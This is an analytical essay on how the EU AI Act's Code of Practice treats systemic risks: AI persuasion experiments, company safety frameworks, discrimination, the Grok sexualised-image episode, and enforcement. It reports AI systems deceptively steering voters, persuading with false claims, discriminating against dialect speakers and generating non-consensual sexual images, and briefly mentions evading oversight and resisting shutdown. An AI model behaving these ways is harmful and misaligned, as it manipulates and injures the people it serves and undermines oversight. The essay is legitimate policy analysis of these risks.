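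Suppose a political consultancy builds a chatbot on a frontier model, advertises it on a large social network as a neutral election guide, and secretly instructs it to steer users towards one party. The hidden steering looks like a deceptive technique under Article 5. But the consultancy could reply that one changed vote does not significantly harm the voter. A regulator would then have to argue that the voters suffered significant harm as a group.

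The model's provider cannot rely on that reply. Before release, it has to consider whether customers could do this to large numbers of people, even if no single voter suffers much. The social network has to consider how its advertising and recommendations affect the election. If the consultancy used a small, older model instead, Article 5 and the social network's duties would still apply, but that model's provider would have no duty to assess systemic risk.

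### Experiments with expert persuaders

The best evidence that models could do this comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the research. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers assigned the partners at random and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

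Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them a reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
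| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models from four companies | – | About 13 |

No human persuader did better than the AI average. Coaching, which included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

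In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

That makes the AI roughly three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise. The control group had only 341 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, the AI would be less than twice as effective. The direct comparison is more precise, with the AI raising 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

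### Why the models did better

The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation and the slowed ones about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making false claims.

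This brings the experiments closer to the Code's description. The researchers instructed the models to provide information, not to deceive, so they measured persuasion rather than harmful manipulation. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, a campaign that ignores accuracy could get similar results. The Code also addresses people who don't know what is influencing them, which was true of these participants. Telling them might not have helped much, because earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

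The explanation also complicates the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Models well behind the frontier can also write long replies quickly, and the researchers' selection included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Hacker and colleagues cite large-scale manipulation as one example of why the law should not tie systemic risk to the frontier. Newer models may still be better at manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best performer before the donation experiment, so ability seems to matter as well as speed.

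### From one conversation to a population

An AI that persuades individuals affects a whole population only if enough people talk to it. If a campaign in a country with 50 million voters gets 1% of them to chat with its AI for 14 minutes, and their opinions shift by an average of 13 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.13 points. Most people will not talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long unless they are paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure often matters more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion.

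The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable lasting effect. In the invented country, the average shift would shrink from 0.13 points to about 0.02. This fading matters less to a campaign that talks to people the day before they vote.

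For canvassers, talking to 500,000 people for 14 minutes each would take almost 117,000 hours and cost about £16 million at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid. But a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, so staff no longer limit how many people a campaign can reach. It could also talk to the same voters repeatedly, though nobody has yet tested whether the effects accumulate.

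The experiments also don't show that these conversations change election results, because they measured policy views and small donations, not votes. If rival campaigns used equally good models, their efforts might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that influence could then shift to the companies that build the models, which decide what positions their models will argue for.

The experiments are weaker evidence about high-stakes decision-makers, since the participants were paid volunteers on a survey platform. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. A minister's expertise might therefore reduce the advantage without removing it. But ministers usually get advice from people they know, and all the persuaders in the experiments were strangers.

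The results are therefore good evidence of a capability, which a Signatory needs for its risk tiers, but weak evidence of the probability and severity of harm, which the Signatory must also estimate.

### Why persuasion is hard to put in tiers

Because harmful manipulation is a specified risk, a Signatory must define tiers for it even if it finds persuasion unsuitable for them.

*Bench-2-CoP* notes that the Code does not explicitly connect the four systemic risks to particular capabilities, so the researchers had to work out the connections themselves. They took harmful manipulation to mean large-scale deception, political interference and social destabilisation. These are outcomes in society, which a company cannot observe in a test before release.

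Tiers are easier to define for cyber offence because tasks can be measured by how long they would take a human expert. In its example framework, METR suggests a tier for models that solve, half of the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A similar tier for persuasion would have to specify the topic, the audience, the length of the conversation and the time between the conversation and the measurement. The result also depends on the product's settings. The same model beat expert debaters at full speed but only matched them when the researchers slowed it down, so it could be in either of two tiers.

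A Signatory could base the unreached tier that Measure 4.1 requires on lasting effects, for example a shift of at least 10 points that remains after six months. Such a shift is measurable, and the models in the experiments were far below it. The more obvious tier, "more persuasive than human experts", would not qualify because models have already reached it in text conversations with strangers.

Results for this tier would arrive six months after the test, by which time the company would probably have released another model. The AI's effect in the follow-up was about 14% of its original size. If a new model's effect faded at the same rate, the model would have to move people by about 70 points at first for 10 to remain. The tier might therefore be so high that no model reached it, even if many were doing harm. A lower tier of 3 points would be within the uncertainty of the current estimate,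 whose upper limit is 3.3.

Researchers also have to test manipulation on people, and they cannot ethically cause the harm they want to measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* focuses mainly on the model's behaviour, because testers can reliably observe it before release. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that examined both the model's behaviour and its effects on participants. The researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model with or without explicit instructions to steer them, or to a comparison group without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. They assessed efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it), and debriefed the participants afterwards.

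### What OpenAI and Google have done

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the Code put manipulation on its fixed list of systemic risks. The company then signed the Code and needed a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and it lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks.

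The document has a table of three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. The part on manipulation calls the approach "exploratory" and refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and says that it is still at an early stage with manipulation.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a test cannot show how many people a campaign will reach, and a company can see when hundreds of accounts on its service produce the same political message. But the Code already requires monitoring in addition to risk tiers. Monitoring also begins after the decision to release, and a campaign could be over before anyone noticed it.

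Based on the public summary, OpenAI does not meet Measure 4.1 for manipulation. The full Framework, which only the AI Office receives, may contain a manipulation tier, but the company's description of its progress makes a well-developed one unlikely. OpenAI could cite a recital of the Code that favours alternative methods if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety, but it would have to show that monitoring achieves this. Another recital stresses precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which counts against postponing the tier.

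The summary's description of systemic risk also fits manipulation poorly. Its main example is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, figures like those in California's SB 53. An influence campaign may last for months without killing anyone. The wording allows for other kinds of severe harm but gives no measure for them. OpenAI's description of manipulation also focuses on public opinion and elections and leaves out high-stakes decision-makers.

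Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. A company representative said that new evaluations for this capability included human participants (Axios, 2025, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

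The level gives Google a tier, which OpenAI's summary lacks, but the announced definition does not specify how large a change is "substantial". The definition also covers only misuse, while the Code includes models that manipulate people without being instructed to. Google DeepMind still called the level exploratory in March 2026.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the manipulation level and adds lower "tracked" levels for less extreme dangers from CBRN, AI research and misalignment, but not from manipulation. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches no level, so a model can become steadily more persuasive without reaching one until it could contribute to severe harm. An alert threshold is supposed to give some warning before then. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but criticises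 its reliance on the company's own judgement.

If a model does reach the level, Google can take into account what other publicly available models can do. Google argues in its framework that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if others are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Several companies could make that argument about persuasion at once, since the models that out-persuaded the experts came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. As with cyber offence, the Code leaves open whether the argument counts.

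## Discrimination and sexualised images: harms left off the fixed list

Every draft of the Code included harmful manipulation on its fixed list. Large-scale discrimination was on the list for about four months before the drafters removed it. A Signatory must therefore assess whether its model could distort an election, but it decides for itself whether a model that marks down job applicants from ethnic minorities poses a systemic risk.

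### Four versions of the list

The independent experts who wrote the Code published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four of them (cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and manipulation) stayed on the list with changed wording. The table shows what happened to the other two, and to two harms that were never on the fixed list.

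| Harm | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | For "potential consideration" | An example for the provider's own search |
| Privacy violations | Not listed | To be considered | For "potential consideration" | An example for the provider's own search |
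| Sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | Not listed | To be considered | For "potential consideration" | An example for the provider's own search |

According to *EU's draft AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters originally listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. They later made it part of loss of control, which kept the danger in the Code but removed the need for separate tiers. A Signatory could base all its loss-of-control tiers on a model's ability to evade oversight and have none for AI research. Anthropic and Google set thresholds for AI research anyway.

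The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a full entry on discrimination. The entry covered models whose tendencies cause illegal discrimination against large numbers of people, for example when many organisations use them for high-stakes decisions or when products inherit a model's bias. It did not cover deliberate use of a model to discriminate. In the same draft, the AI Office noted that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, need a uniform meaning of systemic risk. The list stayed in the Code, which binds only Signatories.

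The EU AI Office's survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), had also asked participants how the list should address AI-generated images of child abuse and intimate images made without consent. The second draft named both, but only among the risks that Signatories had to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination into that weaker group and renamed the group "other types of risks for potential consideration". This mattered in practice because risk tiers were now mandatory only for the selected risks, according to a drafters' note quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

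The final version of the Code no longer has a group of risks for "potential consideration", but Appendix 1.4 still singles out four risks that every Signatory must assess, and discrimination is not among them. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, is therefore only partly right that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, a change it welcomes.

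### What rights groups and legislators argued

Critics of the third draft started from the Act's wording. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights among the five interests it lists, and recital 110 mentions harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, made the fullest legal argument in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

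CDT argues that a Code that plays down fundamental rights is inconsistent with other provisions. The serious incidents that providers must report include infringements of rules that protect fundamental rights, so a provider could have to report a case of discrimination without having been required to look for that risk. Article 41(1) also allows the Commission to write its own rules if technical standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT finds it "perplexing" that the same gap would be acceptable in the Code.

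CDT's main objection is that the third draft applied the test of high-impact capabilities twice. The Act already uses these capabilities to decide which models have the heavier duties, and the draft used them again to decide which of those models' risks count. The members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act, together with a representative of the Spanish presidency, raised the same objection in a letter to the Commission. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz and the 5Rights Foundation, cites the negotiators' view that systemic risks are significant because of their reach or their effects and need no further narrowing.

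This objection conflicts with the text of the Act, because the second test comes from Article 3(65) itself. That article requires a systemic *risk* to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities", whatever Article 51 provides about models. The negotiators' account of what they meant is good evidence of how they reached the compromise, but a court would give much more weight to the words they adopted. Recital 110 doesn't resolve the conflict either, because its passage on bias reports what international approaches have identified, and a recital is not binding.

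CDT also argues that, even accepting the condition, discrimination can meet it. It cites 2024 research on African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. The research found that larger language models can understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against people who use it. If that is generally true, the most advanced models create a higher level of this risk than weaker ones do, which is what the level reading of "specific" requires. A finding about one American dialect doesn't establish this for European languages or for the models of 2026, but it does show that nobody can assume bias stays the same as models improve.

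Scale can also change the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten use software built on the same model, and the model always judges her the same way, the chance is 30%. A flaw that used to lose her one interview would then shut her out of a whole labour market. For this reason, CDT argues that the Code should consider the scale of a model's impact as well as its new abilities. But an old model used by all ten employers would do the same damage, so reach alone does not make the risk specific to the most advanced models.

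### Why the drafters took discrimination off the list

In the third draft, the drafters gave two reasons for leaving these harms off the fixed list. They had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and had found that some serious risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies.

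The Act's text supports the first reason, because the word "specific" would have no effect if a risk counted whenever an advanced model could cause it. Article 3(65) also refers to *capabilities*, while the second draft described discrimination as the result of a model's tendencies. However, the drafters did not apply this standard evenly. They kept loss of control on the list, although it also depends heavily on tendencies. They also kept harmful manipulation, although some of the persuasive advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from writing long replies quickly, which older models can do as well.

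The Act had not changed between December and March either. The second draft had discrimination on its list, and it already named "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the considerations behind that list. After reading 336 responses to that draft, the drafters changed how much weight they gave to those words.

According to the joint letter, the chairs gave two further reasons in an explainer they published with the third draft. They wanted to make it as easy as possible to comply with the Act by building on a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". They also thought that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models.

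The letter's signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer, including those of Google, Meta and xAI, fail to address human rights and child abuse images in a meaningful way. If the Code took its risks from those frameworks, some harms would have stayed off the list only because the companies had ignored them. But a voluntary code can legitimately draw on existing practice, since requiring a test that nobody knows how to run would only produce paperwork.

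The argument about products is stronger, because a model provider does not know which applicants a company will screen, what else the company will consider or whether a person will check the result. In its response to the draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine and do not separately certify every vehicle built with it. The comparison works for bias already in the model, which the provider can measure, but less well for discrimination that depends on what a customer does with the model.

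Industry was divided. Hugging Face, which supports open models, complained in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft enshrined two of "the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency, and worried about the effect on smaller developers. Torchio and Goodger report that companies, particularly foreign ones, strongly opposed strict rules on risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign. The critics in Tech Policy Press describe a meeting, held under a rule against naming speakers, at which a participant said that requirements had to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. This suggests that the dispute was about more than legal interpretation, although a single anonymous remark is weak evidence of the drafters' motives.

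### Whether other laws cover the gap

Suppose a software company uses a frontier model to build a tool that sorts job applications, and the model is biased against some applicants. EU equality law already forbids the employer to discriminate, whatever software it uses, which is the best argument for the drafters' decision to leave discrimination off the fixed list. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination and bring a case, and neither she nor the employer can inspect the model.

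The AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk AI systems, but according to CDT, that still leaves gaps. The Act requires a tool's provider to manage only risks it can reduce through the tool's design or through technical information, and redesigning the tool may not remove bias in the underlying model. The rules on checking data for bias also apply to the provider, which usually did not train the model and, CDT adds, receives only minimal information about the training data. A chatbot that gives career advice may not be a high-risk system, in which case none of these duties apply.

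The drafters' reference to these rules is weaker now than when they wrote it, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, and the ones for recruitment tools now apply from 2 December 2027.

CDT finds similar problems with the other three laws:

- The GDPR applies to a model only if the model contains personal data, and the EU's data protection authorities decide this case by case.
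- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, so it covers a model provider only if the provider also runs such a service and uses the model there.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

CDT shows that no other law requires the developer of a model to look for bias before thousands of companies build on it, though this does not mean that discrimination by AI is lawful anywhere in the EU. The gap is a good argument for legislation, but it cannot by itself change the meaning of "specific".

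### What remains for a harm that is not on the list

The final text drops the wording "potential consideration". In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Chapter, Measure 2.1, point (1), requires Signatories to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A Signatory therefore cannot leave out discrimination simply by overlooking it. The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 also include capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

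The final text improves on the third draft less than it appears to. CDT read that draft as already requiring providers to consider foreseeable risks to rights and select those specific to high-impact capabilities, and objected that this instruction actively discouraged them from assessing such risks. Under the final text, the provider still decides whether a harm is systemic, and "specific to high-impact capabilities" is still an essential characteristic. The search for risks that comes before that decision is now more structured.

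If the provider finds that discrimination is a systemic risk, discrimination becomes an "other identified systemic risk", and the provider must take it through the rest of the procedure, from scenarios to the decision on acceptability. Otherwise, the procedure ends there for discrimination.

Outside evaluators are unlikely to correct a provider's wrong answer, because they test the model for the systemic risks that the provider has identified. CDT noticed this limit in the third draft, and it remains in the final text. The AI Office is better placed to object because, as Torchio and Goodger point out, providers must document their search in their Frameworks and Model Reports. But providers have a commercial incentive to keep the list short, since a fifth systemic risk would mean months of testing and rejecting it takes a few paragraphs. OpenAI's public summary of its Framework names only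 the four systemic risks that the Code specifies.

A provider could get a defensible answer from an inexpensive test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it shows its model 10,000 pairs of job applications, identical except that one is written in a regional dialect, and asks which candidate to interview. An unbiased model would choose each version about half the time. Last year's model chose the standard version in 55% of the pairs, and the new model chooses it in 60%. With this many pairs, chance would explain a difference of only one or two points, so the bias has roughly doubled. The provider would then have evidence that the level of this risk is specific to its newest model, and it would have to ask whether enough employers will use the model for the impact to be significant.

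This kind of result also suits the Code's rules on acceptable risk, which do not require tiers for a risk that the provider itself identified. The provider could decide not to release a model that favours one dialect in more than 52% of the pairs.

Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination to the Appendix at the next review of the Code, due in 2027 at the latest. Appendix 1.1 already mentions discrimination, so adding it would matter only if it went on the fixed list.

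### The Grok images

Sexual images made without consent soon tested the same rules. In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would readily turn photographs of real people, including some children, into sexualised images. Someone could reply to a woman's post and tell Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread.

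The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated. Its definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear, and it did not establish how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. The figures therefore do not give the number of victims, and they cover the whole world, not only the EU.

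A Commission spokesperson called the images illegal within days, on 5 January 2026. On 8 January, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers on 9 January, and in mid-January it announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people. On 26 January, the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

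The proceedings are based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), not the AI Act. The DSA's risk rules apply to X because of its size, regardless of how advanced Grok is. The AI Act was much less useful because the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties for the most advanced models. Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, did not then mention sexual images. Ireland's data protection authority opened a separate investigation of X under the GDPR in February.

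These events partly support both sides of the dispute over the list. Other laws covered the harm, and regulators used them quickly. But the Digital Services Act applied only because xAI's chatbot was part of a very large platform. The operator of a small website offering the same model would have had none of the duties that the Commission is now enforcing against X. The proceedings also began about four weeks after the images started to spread.

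### Whether the images were a systemic risk

xAI has signed the Safety and Security Chapter, though not the rest of the Code, so Measure 2.1 applied to its most advanced models. Since the examples in Appendix 1.1 include both kinds of image, xAI had to put them on its list of possible risks. It then had to check them against conditions that closely follow Article 3(65).

| Condition in Article 3(65) | The Grok images |
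|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably not, because much weaker models can make similar pictures |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes if the market includes the rights that protect people in it; doubtful if it means only trade |
| Can be propagated at scale across the value chain | Yes for the model's ability, which goes into every product built on it; the pictures themselves spread among X's users |

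The first condition decides the case, because the danger came mainly from the way X distributed the tool. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years before January 2026, and anyone could download image models able to do the same. If X had replaced Grok's image generator with an older one but still let anyone use it under any photograph, the pictures would have looked cruder but done much the same harm. Removing that function while keeping the new generator would have prevented most of the harm.

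xAI's critics could answer that newer models follow a plain instruction more reliably and preserve a person's face better, which makes the pictures more convincing and easier to produce. That would be an increase in risk, and a provider could measure it by giving the same requests to its new model and to a free one. But the difference would have to be significant, and it is hard to believe that it accounted for more than a small part of what happened.

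A model's reach can establish an impact on the Union market, but the conditions for systemic risk are cumulative, so reach cannot make up for a risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The legislators who wrote to the Commission in 2025 considered the models' reach and the damage to rights sufficient. Hacker and colleagues accept that the current text requires a link to frontier capabilities, but gave similar images as a reason to change it.

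Several of the Code's contributing characteristics fit the episode. The harm grew with Grok's reach, it spread within days, and nobody can recall every copy of a shared picture. These characteristics only help to identify a risk that also has the essential ones, so they would not have changed the result.

The AI Act classifies models one by one, and a separate image model probably made the pictures. That model would not have been classified as having systemic risk if it took less than 10^25 operations to train and was not among the most advanced models. xAI's language model, which interprets the requests, very likely was classified that way. The Code requires providers to examine a model's access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk, so xAI could not have dismissed the images on the ground that a different model made them.

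Under the Code, xAI had to consider the risk of sexualised images, but it could have concluded in good faith that the risk was not systemic. The Code would then have required no safeguards against it. The mid-January restrictions suggest that some safeguards had been available from the start.

### The ban from 2 December 2026

The EU responded by prohibiting the conduct, without changing the definition of systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus added sexual images of this kind to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, and the prohibition applies from 2 December 2026.

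In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council announced an agreement that includes a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The ban covers images, video and sound. Companies may not place a system on the EU market for creating such material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent its creation. Organisations may not use AI systems to create such material.

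The part about safety measures matters most for a product like Grok, which was not designed mainly to undress people. If the ban covered only purpose-built apps, the provider of a general chatbot could reply that its users had misused it. Now the provider has to show that it took reasonable precautions. The ban applies even if the model is not among the most advanced, the harm is not specific to it and few people use it, so it covers a small app built on an old model as well as a frontier chatbot.

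"Reasonable" will need interpretation. No filter stops every determined user, but one that blocks the word "undress" and lets through a request for "transparent clothes" would probably not be enough. Many of the Grok pictures may fall outside the ban because they showed adults in bikinis rather than intimate parts or sexual activity, though such pictures can still humiliate their subjects.

The ban applies to AI systems, so it doesn't require model developers to search for this harm before release. Under the Code, that still depends on the provider's own finding. The Act is also hard to apply to someone who downloads an image model and runs it at home, because its rules for people who use AI systems exempt personal, non-professional activity. The relevant law for them is the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires Member States to make it a crime to produce and publicly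 share such images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member States have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law.

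## Providers outside the Code and the Commission's first use of its powers

The Code's fixed list, risk tiers and reporting deadlines bind only companies that have signed it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so its duties come from the Act alone. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, and it began by sending questions to more than 30 companies.

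### What a signature changes

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

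Article 55(2) attaches a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, so Hacker and colleagues, among others, are mistaken in saying that the Code creates one. A presumption would require the Commission to treat a provider as compliant until it could show otherwise, whereas a Signatory has only a recognised way of demonstrating compliance. Under the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

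A Signatory could therefore complete every step in the Code and still breach Article 55, for example if its tests missed an obvious danger. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code, so a Signatory that skips a Measure can try to show that it met its legal duty another way. OpenAI would have to do this for harmful manipulation if its full Framework, like the public summary, has no tier for that risk.

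Signing still has practical advantages. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the AI Office concentrates on whether Signatories follow the Code, while other providers should expect more requests for information and access to their models. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. EUbusiness reports that the AI Office planned to work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that adhere to the Code.

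### What binds Meta

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act. The Code is more specific than the Act, as this comparison of the duties on systemic risk shows.

| Question | Signatory | Provider outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks must it assess? | The four specified risks, and any others it finds to be systemic | Every risk that meets Article 3(65), with no fixed list |
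| How does it decide that a risk is acceptable? | Tiers and a safety margin that it sets in advance | The Act prescribes no method |
| Who tests the model? | Its own staff and, normally, independent evaluators | The Act requires adversarial testing but does not expressly require outsiders |
| When must it report a serious incident? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" |
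| What does it give the AI Office? | A Framework and a Model Report | Evidence that its own methods are adequate |

The difference in reporting deadlines could soon matter for Meta, which is not a Signatory. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists Meta with Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. A Signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If Meta took ten, it could argue that this was not an undue delay, and the AI Office would have to explain why it was.

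Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. These would include Meta's Llama 3 405B. Any newer model that Meta has placed on the EU market had to comply from its release.

There is little public evidence that Meta was still outside the Code in late 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), published in October, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories and does not mention Meta, but it gives those five only as examples. If Meta has signed since, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies to it but still applies to any other provider outside the Code.

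### Whether the AI Office can use the Code's list anyway

A provider outside the Code might decide not to assess harmful manipulation. It could argue that the persuasive advantage in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came largely from writing quickly, which older models can also do, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Signatories cannot make this argument because the Code's list of risks is fixed, but the Act allows a provider outside the Code to make it.

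The AI Office could not simply answer that the Code lists manipulation as a systemic risk, because that would make a voluntary document binding and the alternative in Article 55(2) meaningless. It would have to argue from Article 3(65) that the newest models significantly increase the risk. Those experiments provide some evidence, since ability as well as speed seemed to matter, but the outcome would be uncertain. The same argument would be much easier to win for cyber offence.

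The Code's list of four risks can still serve as a set of questions for providers outside the Code. Recital 110 of the Act mentions all four in some form, if disinformation is counted as a kind of manipulation, so the list has a basis in the Act. The Commission's guidelines also suggest that these providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Article 55(2) requires them to demonstrate adequate means of compliance, so they cannot leave out a listed risk without giving reasons.

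The Commission seems to expect more than that. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, reads the requests as showing that the Office expects providers either to sign the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". That is stricter than the Act, under which a provider that does not sign needs another way of complying with the Act itself, not with the Code's chapters. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That requirement comes from the Code. Article 55 does not expressly contain it, and recital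 114 treats internal and external testing as alternatives.

The Code's four risks may not be a complete list. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's statement at the start of enforcement named all four. The Indian Express, reporting on the same day, also included threats to basic rights among the large-scale harms that providers must address. A provider outside the Code can argue that a listed risk is not systemic, but it has no fixed list to rely on if the AI Office asks about discrimination.

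### The ladder of powers

The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk that technical compliance dialogues with providers are its "first tool of choice". It may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough. A Commission official also promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Soares.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | At any time, with a stated purpose and deadline |
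| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level |
| 93 | Require safeguards, or require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate; safeguards against a systemic risk require an evaluation first |
| 101 | Fine the provider | If it intentionally or negligently broke the Act, ignored a request or measure, or refused access |

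The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 200 billion could be fined up to EUR 6 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of EUR 50 million could be fined up to EUR 15 million, or 30% of its turnover. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

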